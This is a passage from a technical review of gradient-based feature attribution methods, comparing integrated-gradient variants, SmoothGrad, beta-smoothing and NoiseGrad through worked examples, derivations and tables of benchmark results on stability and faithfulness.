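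The table shows the results of applying all these methods, with a baseline of zero, to the two-term function at (1, 1) and to $3x_1 - x_2$ at (4, 2). For ERIG, $\tau$ is 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend.

| Method | Two-term function | $3x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.25 and −0.25 | 12 and −2 |
| Guided IG | 1.25 and −0.25 | 12 and −2 |
| Geodesic IG | 1.25 and −0.25 | 12 and −2 |
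| IDG | 1 and 1 | 120 and −20 |
| Path-Sampled IG | 0.75 and −0.5 | 6 and −1 |
| IDGI | 0.5 and 0.5 | 9 and 1 |
| ERIG | 0.5 and 0.5 | 9.35 and 0.65 |

IDGI and ERIG give the intuitive answer for the two-term function but do not show that $x_2$ lowers the linear model's output. Their weights are never negative, so if the output rises all along the path, no feature can get a negative score. Myana and colleagues separately describe a signed version of ERIG.

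Because the formula does not include distance, a feature can also get credit when it hasn't changed. For $F = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 1) and an input of (1, 1), only $x_1$ changes. IG gives $x_1$ the whole rise of 1, while IDGI gives $x_1$ 0.785 and $x_2$ the remaining 0.215.

ERIG goes further and gives a positive weight even to a feature that the model ignores completely, because the exponential of zero is 1. The temperature $\tau$ also has no natural scale. Multiplying a model's output by 10 multiplies the squared gradients by 100, so the same $\tau$ concentrates the credit on far fewer features.

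The next table lists the axioms each method satisfies. All the methods also satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the function and its gradients.

| Method | Completeness | Zero for ignored features | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided IG | yes | yes | for the model explained | no |
| Geodesic IG | yes | yes | if the shortest path is unique | no |
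| IDG | no | yes | yes | no |
| Path-Sampled IG | no | yes | yes | yes |
| IDGI | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ERIG | yes | no | yes | no |

### What the temperature in ERIG guarantees

Myana and colleagues prove a bound on how much an ERIG attribution can change when the input moves by a small step $\eta$. Let $L_f$ be the steepest slope of the model, $L_g$ the fastest rate at which its gradient changes, and $|\Gamma|$ the length of the path. Then, leaving out terms that vanish for small steps,

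$$\|\Delta A\| \le \Big(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2}L_g|\Gamma|\Big)\|\eta\| + \frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,|\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\|$$

The first term covers changes in how the output rises along the path, and the second covers changes in how the method divides each rise among the features. Doubling $\tau$ halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

$L_g$ is infinite for a ReLU network, so the bound applies only to a smoothed copy of the network. The bound also can't be used to choose the temperature, because its second term is smallest when the weights are all equal, and the division then contains no information about the model. Myana and colleagues chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment. Agreement with removal tests and with object outlines was best at intermediate temperatures, but their measure of noise kept improving as the weights became more even.

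### Results that conflict

Kapishnikov and colleagues report better scores for Guided IG than for IG in most of their comparisons, but later tests do not always confirm this. In the table below, lower is better for deletion and higher is better for the rest.

| Test | Model or data | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, Kapishnikov and colleagues | ResNet, ImageNet | 0.669 | 0.711 |
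| Human annotations, same source | Retinal images | 0.833 | 0.619 |
| Human annotations, 20 anchors, same source | Retinal images | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Revealing top regions, same source | ResNet, Open Images | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| Deletion, Walker and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.181 | 0.155 |
| Deletion, Myana and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.388 | 0.577 |
| Deletion, Myana and colleagues | ViT-B, Oxford pets | 0.489 | 0.435 |
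| Masking, Salek and Enguehard | ConvNeXt, Pascal VOC | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The retinal images are inputs to a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Without anchors, Guided IG did worse on them than an edge detector, which scored 0.643. Adding anchors fixed this, perhaps because they kept the path closer to images the model could recognize, though Kapishnikov and colleagues did not establish the cause. On ordinary photographs, fewer anchors generally gave better agreement with the annotations. A user with a new kind of data would not know in advance how many anchors to use.

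The two deletion results for ResNet-101 conflict. In Myana and colleagues' tests, Guided IG had worse deletion scores than IG on all six ImageNet models but better ones on three of five models trained on pictures of pets. Walker and colleagues used a different deletion procedure, different software and fewer steps for IG, any of which might explain the disagreement. A method's lead in one group's deletion test is therefore not reliable evidence that it will lead in another's.

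### What human annotations can show

Kapishnikov and colleagues' edge detector is a useful control because it doesn't use the model. It compares each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbors, so its heatmap would be the same for a random network. It still scored about 0.61 on ImageNet, where chance is 0.5 and IG scored 0.63 to 0.67. On Open Images, another photo dataset, it scored 0.606, higher than IG's 0.557.

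A method can therefore score higher on this measure by drawing objects more clearly, whether or not the model uses them. A faithful heatmap would score low if the classifier relied on the background.

Overlap with an outline also depends on how widely a method spreads its scores. Myana and colleagues scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a series of thresholds, and compared those pixels with the outline. On ResNet-101, the average overlap was 0.162 for ERIG and 0.021 for IDGI, although their deletion scores were nearly equal (0.327 and 0.321). A heatmap with a few very bright pixels will have almost nothing above the thresholds. Taking the square root of every score would enlarge the marked area without changing the order of the pixels, so part of ERIG's advantage could come from spreading its scores more evenly.

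### What removed pixels and rankings can show

Removal tests measure the model's output, so a good result on them is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a human-drawn outline. The two kinds of test can rank methods differently on the same model. On Open Images, with scores averaged over black and white baselines, Guided IG without anchors scored higher than IG against human annotations (0.625 to 0.572) but lower when the top regions were revealed to the model (0.634 to 0.694).

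However, most removal tests use only the order of the scores, so crediting a pixel with 90 percent of the output instead of 10 percent does not change the result if the order stays the same. This is why IDG can violate completeness and still get the best deletion score. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own tests, where ERIG led the strongest rival by an average of 0.44 percent on ImageNet but trailed by 0.40 percent on the pet photographs. These results give little reason to prefer ERIG's rankings to those of IDGI.

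Deletion and insertion tests can also fail to distinguish attributions when features carry redundant evidence. For $\min(1, x_1 + 2x_2)$ at (1, 1), deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and deleting both reduces it to 0. Every ranking therefore produces the same deletion curve and the same insertion curve, so neither test can distinguish Guided IG's scores of 1 and 0 from IG's scores of 1/3 and 2/3.

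Partly erased images also raise the problem of unfamiliar inputs. FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset, reduces this problem by assembling each bird from annotated parts, so an experimenter can remove a whole wing or beak. It also records which sets of parts are enough to identify a species, though a trained model may rely on others. Myana and colleagues found that ERIG led by 3.4 percent on the dataset's completeness score, which measures whether an explanation finds enough parts to identify the bird. It was within 1.5 percent of the best method on correctness. These differences are modest compared with its advantage in stability.

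### What a 47-fold gain in stability can show

Across the ImageNet and pet models, ERIG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. Much of this gain may come from its scores being small and evenly spread, because two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the attribution, which is small if the scores are small. For example, suppose a method distributes an output change of 1 over the 150,528 values of a color image. The list of scores has a Euclidean length of 1 if one value gets everything, but only 0.0026 if all values get the same amount, so far less can change.

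The third measure divides the change in the attribution by the attribution's length. On the six ImageNet models, ERIG's advantage over the next-best method was only 1.4-fold to 13-fold by this measure, compared with 31-fold to 200-fold for the largest absolute change. The relative measure still favors uniform scores. Adding the same constant to every pixel's score makes the attribution longer without increasing its changes, so the relative change shrinks, but the heatmap looks the same once software rescales it from its lowest to its highest value.

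Myana and colleagues' noise measure has a similar weakness. It is the negative base-10 logarithm of the estimated noise variance, so dividing every score by 1,000 improves the result by 6 points, although the rescaled picture does not change. ERIG's lead on the ImageNet models was 6.7 to 10.5 points.

A fairer comparison would subtract each attribution's average, rescale the result to a common length, and then measure how much it changes between nearly identical images. This would show whether the visible pattern is more stable, but not whether it describes the model. Myana and colleagues warn that lower noise and greater stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

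## Averaging gradients and softening activations

Smoothing methods need no baseline, unlike path methods, which add up gradients between a baseline and the input. Some smoothing methods average the gradient over points near the input, and others compute it on a copy of the network whose activation functions have their kinks rounded off. Both kinds mainly address sharp curvature, although under some conditions they also help with saturation.

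### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced the best-known smoothing method. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise width $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the input and add an independent random number to every feature of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the gradient at each copy.
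4. Average the $n$ gradients.

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

To motivate the method, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise of width 0.01 to a photograph, a change too small for a human to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel varied greatly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The researchers conjectured that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from such fluctuations and has no deeper meaning. They also acknowledged that the method might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

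In a random sample of 200 photographs, Smilkov et al. (2017) found SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, particularly for objects on a uniform background. They judged this by eye, so it is evidence that the maps look plausible to people. The same averaging can be applied to other attribution methods, and they tried it with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

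### The gradient of a blurred network

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. Let $F_\sigma$ be the network's average output over noisy copies of its input:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

This is the original function blurred with a Gaussian, much as photo software blurs a picture. Moving $x$ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount, so the slope of the average output is the average of the slopes:

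$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

ReLU networks satisfy this too, because a random copy lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore converges to the gradient of the blurred network as the number of copies grows. Sarpong and Commey point out that this no longer holds if a program averages the absolute values of the gradients, which does not produce the gradient of any smoothed model.

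Blurring also limits how fast the gradient can change. Suppose the network's slope is at most $L$ everywhere. For normally distributed noise, integration by parts (a result known as Stein's lemma) expresses the Hessian of the blurred network through first derivatives alone:

$$H_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{\top}\big]$$

Take any two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. The component of the gradient along $v$ is never larger than $L$, and the noise along $u$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Hence

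$$|v^{\top}H_\sigma u| \le \frac{L}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\varepsilon^{\top}u| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{L}{\sigma} \approx 0.80\,\frac{L}{\sigma}$$

The gradient of the blurred network changes by at most this much per unit of distance, even if the original network has many kinks. The function $|x|$ shows that the limit can't be lowered. Its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and after blurring, it rises there at a rate of exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$.

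*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller limit of $L/(2\sigma)$, which $|x|$ violates. The proof drops a factor of two when it bounds the difference between two probability distributions. Restoring that factor gives $L/\sigma$, which is correct and only slightly looser than the limit above.

For photographs, the limit guarantees very little. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise of width 0.15, it allows the gradient to change by up to 5.3$L$ per unit of distance. Two gradients of length at most $L$ can never differ by more than 2$L$, so the limit is informative only for moves shorter than about 0.38. Spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a move of that length changes each value by a quarter of a gray level, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks changed values by up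 to eight gray levels.

The limit also applies to the gradient itself and not to its direction, which can still turn quickly where the gradient is short.

### Ripples and plateaus

In the earlier function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, the slope of the ripple reaches 10, while the slope in $x_1$ is always 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.003$, the factor is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, so the ripple's steepest slope falls to 0.11 and ranking the inputs by gradient correctly puts $x_1$ first.

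Averaging a finite number of copies achieves this only partly. The ripple's slope varies between copies with a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies is typically off by 1.0, which is as large as the slope of $x_1$. Reducing the error to 0.11 would take about 4,000 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their heatmaps beyond 50 copies, but individual scores can still be inaccurate when a heatmap looks stable.

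Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies off the plateau. For example, the one-unit network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $\min(x, 1)$, has slope 1 below $x = 1$ and slope 0 above it. Its averaged gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that probability is practically zero at $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.023 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.159 at $\sigma = 1$.

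A function from the discussion of curvature combines both obstacles:

$$F = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.001\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

At $x_1 = 1$, a step of 0.031 in $x_2$ turned the plain gradient by 143 degrees. With noise of width 0.03, the same step turns the blurred gradient by less than 4 degrees, and $x_1$ ranks first throughout. The slope along $x_1$ is still only 0.034, so the explanation is now stable and ranks the inputs correctly, but it doesn't measure how much $x_1$ contributed.

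In image networks, SmoothGrad's noise may reach the bend more often than the conjecture about small fluctuations implies. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) observed in *NoiseGrad* that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, the amount Smilkov and colleagues recommend, pushes inputs across the decision boundary and clearly lowers accuracy. Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region around the boundary.

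Softmax shrinks the gradients of confident predictions, so when the explained output is a probability, noisy copies of the image near the decision boundary can dominate the average gradient. The explanation then reflects how the network responds to ambiguous noisy images, which may have little to do with how the output rises from a black image to the photograph.

### Softplus in the explanation only

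In their 2019 work on manipulated heatmaps, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed $\beta$-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation but keeps the ReLUs for the prediction. A smaller $\beta$ makes the kinks rounder, and they found that a value around 1 works well. The explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

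For a single unit, the two methods nearly coincide. Averaging $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ over random shifts of $z$ gives exactly $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)$ if the shifts follow a suitably scaled logistic distribution. Normal noise with standard deviation $1.74/\beta$ gives nearly the same function, and the slopes never differ by more than 0.015. (Dombrowski and colleagues mistakenly call this value a variance.) For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\top}x)$, input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts $z$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the matching $\beta$ is $1.74/(\sigma\|w\|)$.

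The unit in $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a weight of length 1. At $x = 2$, the two methods give these slopes:

| Noise width $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad | Matching $\beta$ | $\beta$-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 17.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 3.47 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 1.74 | 0.150 |

Dombrowski and colleagues state a theorem of exact equivalence for a one-layer network. Their proof adds independent logistic noise to every feature, but a weighted sum of several logistic variables is not itself logistic, so the equivalence is exact only if the unit has a single input feature.

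The theorem does not cover deeper networks, where a chain of ReLUs shows how much SmoothGrad and $\beta$-smoothing can differ. Applying ReLU ten times gives the same result as applying it once, since the first ReLU already removes negative values. SmoothGrad depends only on the function, so with enough noisy copies of the input, its slope at $x = 0$ is one half in both cases. $\beta$-smoothing softens each of the ten units, which gives them slopes of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on at $x = 0$. The product of the ten slopes is 1/11, whatever the value of $\beta$.

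This is because SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input, and the earlier layers stretch, shrink or block that noise before it reaches a later unit. The second ReLU in the chain never receives a negative value, so no input noise can switch it off, but softplus softens it anyway. Even in a single layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x)/100$ is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but the same $\beta$ smooths the first over a distance in $x$ that is 100 times shorter. $\beta$-smoothing can therefore give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, a weakness it shares with DeepLIFT.

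Dombrowski and colleagues found that averaging gradients and softening activations produced similar-looking, less noisy maps in deep networks. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) takes a related approach, using a formula to soften the network's hard on–off decisions without running the network repeatedly on noisy inputs. It treats this method as complementary to SmoothGrad and also combines the two.

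### Attacks on smoothed heatmaps

Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated photographs so that the heatmaps resembled those of other images. When they lowered $\beta$, the heatmaps became less like the target maps and more like the original ones for all six explanation methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

A further 100 attacks targeted the smoothed maps directly, since an attacker who knows about the smoothing can take it into account. For SmoothGrad, the attacker optimized an average over noisy copies of the image, and for $\beta$-smoothing, the attacker used a softplus network with $\beta = 0.8$. The manipulated maps usually resembled their targets less closely than in attacks on unsmoothed methods, even though the images had changed by a similar amount or more. The two smoothing methods did about equally well.

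The comparison is fairer for SmoothGrad than for $\beta$-smoothing, because the attacks on the plain gradient map and its SmoothGrad version both ran for 1,500 steps. Attacks on five of the six $\beta$-smoothed methods ran for 500 steps or fewer, while attacks on five of the six unsmoothed methods ran for 1,500. Attacks on a smoother surface may need fewer steps, but longer attacks on the $\beta$-smoothed methods might also have succeeded more often.

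Attacks can only show that a particular search failed. A certified explanation comes with a proof that no change within a given distance can alter it by more than a stated amount. The limit of $0.80L/\sigma$ would supply such a proof, but it requires the network's steepest slope, which is hard to compute for a deep network. One way around this is to restrict each copy's scores to the range from 0 to 1, for example by giving a pixel 1 if it is among the top 1,000 in that copy and 0 otherwise. If the pixel's average score is $p$, then moving the input by a distance $d$ cannot lower the average below

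$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$. The same formula with a plus sign limits how far a score can rise.

Suppose one pixel has an average score of 0.9 and another 0.3. The first is guaranteed to stay ahead as long as the input moves by less than 0.90$\sigma$. With noise of width $\sigma = 0.15$, this distance is 0.14, which is less than a tenth of a gray level per value if spread over the whole color image. The guarantee is more useful for changes confined to a few pixels. Because the averages are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, it holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

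Agarwal and colleagues note that a 2019 analysis of a sparsified SmoothGrad, by Alexander Levine, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, requires several changes to the original method. A user who wants the certificate from that analysis must therefore accept the modified explanation.

### SmoothGrad as a local linear fit

Agarwal and colleagues also connect SmoothGrad with LIME's linear surrogates. Their variant, C-LIME, samples from a normal distribution centered on the input, gives all samples the same weight and fits the line by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation:

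$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(a)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(a, F(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)$$

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad, and the right-hand side is the formula for the slopes of the best-fitting line. The gradient of the blurred network is therefore the best linear summary of the original network over all the noisy inputs. With this equality, someone without access to a model's gradients can also estimate SmoothGrad from outputs alone.

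SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ when samples are limited. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 input features. About 100 samples were enough for the two explanations to agree closely, but SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples and changed less between neighboring inputs. Each gradient contains a slope for every feature, whereas C-LIME fits a linear model with an intercept, which needs more samples than there are features. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, C-LIME would need more than 150,000 runs of the model.

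Both methods settled faster with narrower noise in these tests. Wider noise gives a steadier explanation when many copies are averaged, but the copies differ more, so an average over only a few can be less accurate. The tested networks used ELU activations, which have no abrupt kinks, and ReLU networks may need more copies.

### Noise in the weights

Bykov and colleagues' method, NoiseGrad, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input. It multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the explanation on the altered network, and averages the explanations from several such networks. They set the noise width so that accuracy falls by about 5 percent of its margin over random guessing. A ten-class model with 95 percent accuracy, for example, would fall to about 90.8 percent. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, at half the usual width for each.

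They tested the methods on handwritten digits on random photographic backgrounds. The backgrounds contain no information about the digit, so a good explanation should concentrate on the digit. The table gives averages over 256 test images for maps based on the plain gradient.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization on the digit (higher is better) | 0.732 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
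| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.579 | 0.572 |

FusionGrad's maps were about five times as stable as the plain gradient's, but their faithfulness score was only 0.03 higher. Scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.15. NoiseGrad's better stability comes partly from its design, because using the same altered networks for two similar inputs makes the randomness affect both maps in the same way.

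NoiseGrad also gives the exact gradient of an average function, the mean output of all the networks with noisy weights. But unlike SmoothGrad, it has no general limit on curvature. Multiplying the weight in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by a random positive number changes the slope above zero but leaves the kink at $x = 0$ in place. Noise in the weights moves a kink only if the unit also has another input, such as a constant term or a second feature.

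### How wide the noise should be

Smilkov and colleagues tried several noise widths and judged that 10 to 20 percent of the range between an image's smallest and largest values gave the best-looking maps, but said the ideal width depends on the input. Later work still relies on their advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a width of 0.1 and 20 copies. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use 10 percent and 50 copies, which they chose based on visual comparison and the 2017 recommendation. They leave open whether the noise that smoothing removes from the maps encodes real features of the model.

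The noise width $\sigma$ determines which irregularities of the network appear in the explanation. A ripple $A\sin(kx)$ has a maximum slope of $Ak$ before blurring and $Ak\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ afterwards. For ripples of equal height, the blurred slope is largest when $k = 1/\sigma$, a wavelength of about six times the noise width. Slower ripples have gentler slopes, and the noise averages out faster ones. Changing $\sigma$ therefore changes the scale of the explanation, and two widths can legitimately produce different heatmaps of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice as a trade-off between locality and stability.

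*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) calls this combination a band-pass filter. The paper mainly studies a variant that averages squared gradients, and it shows that the variant's maps for a ResNet-50 vary considerably with $\sigma$. Its formula for this variant cannot be right as printed, because the right-hand side is the same for every input. For the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ under wide noise, the formula gives an average squared slope of nearly zero, but the true average is about 50. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from canceling, so this variant keeps ripples that ordinary SmoothGrad removes.

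They suggest either choosing the width whose filter best matches the network or averaging the squared gradients over many widths. Neither beat the old 10 percent rule in a deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better. The 10 percent rule scored 0.157, averaging over widths scored 0.169, and the optimized width scored 0.187. They report that the optimized width adapted better to a dataset of food photographs. However, the procedure for finding that width relies on the faulty formula, which averaging over widths doesn't need.

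For a question about sensitivity, the application can instead determine the noise width. If a laboratory measures a blood marker with a typical error of 3 percent, an explanation computed with noise of that size describes how the model responds to realistic measurement errors. Features with different errors need different widths, which SmoothGrad's formula allows. Photographs rarely have such a natural scale, so maps at several widths are more informative than the single map that looks best.

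## Whether a smoothed explanation still describes the model

SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a smoothed version of the network that made the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this gradient still explains the original network.

### The two arguments

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, warn against smoothing for these reasons:

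1. ReLU networks change sharply in places and sometimes rely on individual pixels.
2. The speckle in a gradient map reflects those sharp changes, so it isn't noise.
3. A smoothed map belongs to a surrogate, a different function that stands in for the network. Two networks that behave differently could share the same smoothed map.

The argument for smoothing starts from what people do with explanations:

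1. People want to know how the model would respond to noticeable changes, not infinitesimal ones.
2. Over such changes, fine ripples in the function barely affect the output, however steep they are.
3. An average gradient therefore predicts the model's behavior better than the slope at a single point.

A smoothed map still describes the original network, though over a wider area than the plain gradient does. Agarwal and colleagues showed that its values, which are the gradient of a different function, are also the slopes of the best linear fit to the original network over the noisy inputs.

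We can work out how wide an area matters for the earlier function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. At (0, 0) its gradient is (1, 10), and its smoothed gradient, with noise of width 0.1, is practically (1, 0). The table shows how well each gradient predicts the effect of random changes to both features. All figures are root mean squares.

| Size of change in each feature | Change in output | Error of plain gradient | Error of smoothed gradient |
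|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000006 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 |

The plain gradient is better for input changes smaller than about 0.0012, a third of one gray level, and the smoothed gradient is better for larger ones. Removing the ripple, which leaves the function $x_1$, gives almost the same smoothed map. This is a defect only if the user cares about a difference that never changes the output by more than 0.01.

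Real networks may not fit either argument neatly. Steep slopes can matter, since Paiton and colleagues found that a short step in the worst direction can ruin a network's accuracy. Speckle can also occur without sharp changes. A linear model with random weights has the same speckled gradient map at every input, so smoothing does not change it.

### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

To measure speckle, Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a heatmap as an image and decompose it into wave patterns, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel flicker. If $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the heatmap $e$ at frequency $\omega$, the expected frequency is

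$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Expected frequency is low for a blurry map and high for a speckled one. It describes how scores differ between neighboring pixels, whereas curvature describes how the gradient differs between neighboring inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a link between the two for data with strongly correlated features, such as images, but the derivation relies on an idealized theory of networks.

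They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network $F$ and the surrogate $\tilde F$, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(F,\tilde F) = \int \|\nabla F(x) - \nabla \tilde F(x)\|^2\,dx$$

Most explanation methods don't specify their surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute measure, the gap (absolute difference) in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient map. They replaced scores with ranks and averaged over 1,000 images. They tested two standard ImageNet models and a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the expected frequency and then the gap, both multiplied by 10,000. Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the printed frequencies.

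| Method | Small network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390, gap 0 | 0.263, gap 0 | 0.222, gap 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, gap 0.104 | 0.247, gap 0.017 | 0.221, gap 0.001 |
| IG | 0.396, gap 0.007 | 0.253, gap 0.010 | 0.221, gap 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300, gap 0.090 | 0.294, gap 0.031 | 0.222, gap 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394, gap 0.005 | 0.254, gap 0.009 | 0.224, gap 0.003 |

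SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27 percent in the small network, but in the bigger models the reduction is only 6 percent (ResNet-50) and less than 1 percent (ViT-B16, a vision transformer). The transformer uses the smooth activation GELU, but after comparing it with a ReLU version, Mehrpanah and colleagues attributed the small differences mostly to the architecture.

Two maps can have a small gap and still highlight different pixels. Turning a heatmap upside down leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so an upside-down gradient map would have a gap of zero from the original. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. It may be one for measuring speckle, but a faithful explanation has to assign its scores to the right pixels. SmoothGrad doesn't need this substitute measure. Its surrogate is the blurred network, so one could measure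 the gap directly from the squared differences between the two maps.

### A test that the plain gradient cannot fail

The gap is the squared difference between an explanation and the gradient, so the plain gradient always has a gap of zero, even on a plateau. For example, the gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ is zero, while SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives a slope of 0.159. Only SmoothGrad's slope reflects that $x$ can raise the output, yet SmoothGrad has the larger gap, 0.025. The gap measures fidelity to the gradient, so it can't show whether an explanation correctly reports contributions.

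Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map. They prove that the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps has an upper limit proportional to the noise width. This limit alone does not prove that the difference grows with the width, and for a linear model the difference is always zero. But in their experiments on image datasets, more smoothing did move maps further from the original.

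They also measure stability across networks trained on different samples of the same data, rather than across changes to the input, and find that smoothing improves it. They recommend fidelity for debugging a misclassification and stability for discoveries about the data, such as which part of a retinal image is related to anemia. For such discoveries, a stable map may be more useful because it reflects fewer of one network's peculiarities.

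Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures. They also prove that a stable model has stable explanations without smoothing, so the trade-off matters mainly for unstable models.

The implications of the result in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) depend on its measure of faithfulness. The paper states that this measure is equivalent to matching the gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. In that case, any map that differs from the gradient must score worse than the gradient, so the definition almost guarantees that smoothing loses some faithfulness.

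Tadesse and colleagues accept the trade-off and let the user set it by weighting closeness to the gradient against similarity between neighboring explanations. Suppose two neighboring inputs have slopes of 10 and −10. With equal weights on the three squared differences (each explanation from its own gradient, and the two explanations from each other), their sum is smallest when the explanations are 3.3 and −3.3. The method still smooths the gradients, but the user specifies weights instead of a noise width.

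### When smoothing improves predictions

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, cites evidence that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness, but also a proof that it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, smoothing reduces infidelity, the average squared error in an explanation's predictions of how chosen perturbations change the output.

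Instability in an explanation can be a symptom of infidelity to the model. Suppose that erasing an object lowers the score by 3 in each of two nearly identical photographs, but the heatmap for one predicts a drop of 5 and the heatmap for the other predicts a drop of 1. The predictions differ by 4 while the true effects are equal, so at least one heatmap must be wrong by 2 or more. The argument does not apply to infinitesimal changes, because the model's slopes at the two photographs may differ, in which case both heatmaps can be correct.

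When a program averages explanations over noisy copies, the errors in their predictions also average. If some copies predict too much and others too little, the errors partly cancel. The theorem makes this precise:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \big(\text{average infidelity over the copies}\big)$$

- $C_1$ is small if the network responds to the perturbations in much the same way at all the copies, while the copies' explanations predict the response at the original input badly.
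- $C_2$ is the squared average error divided by the average squared error. It is never more than 1, and it is small if the errors have opposite signs.

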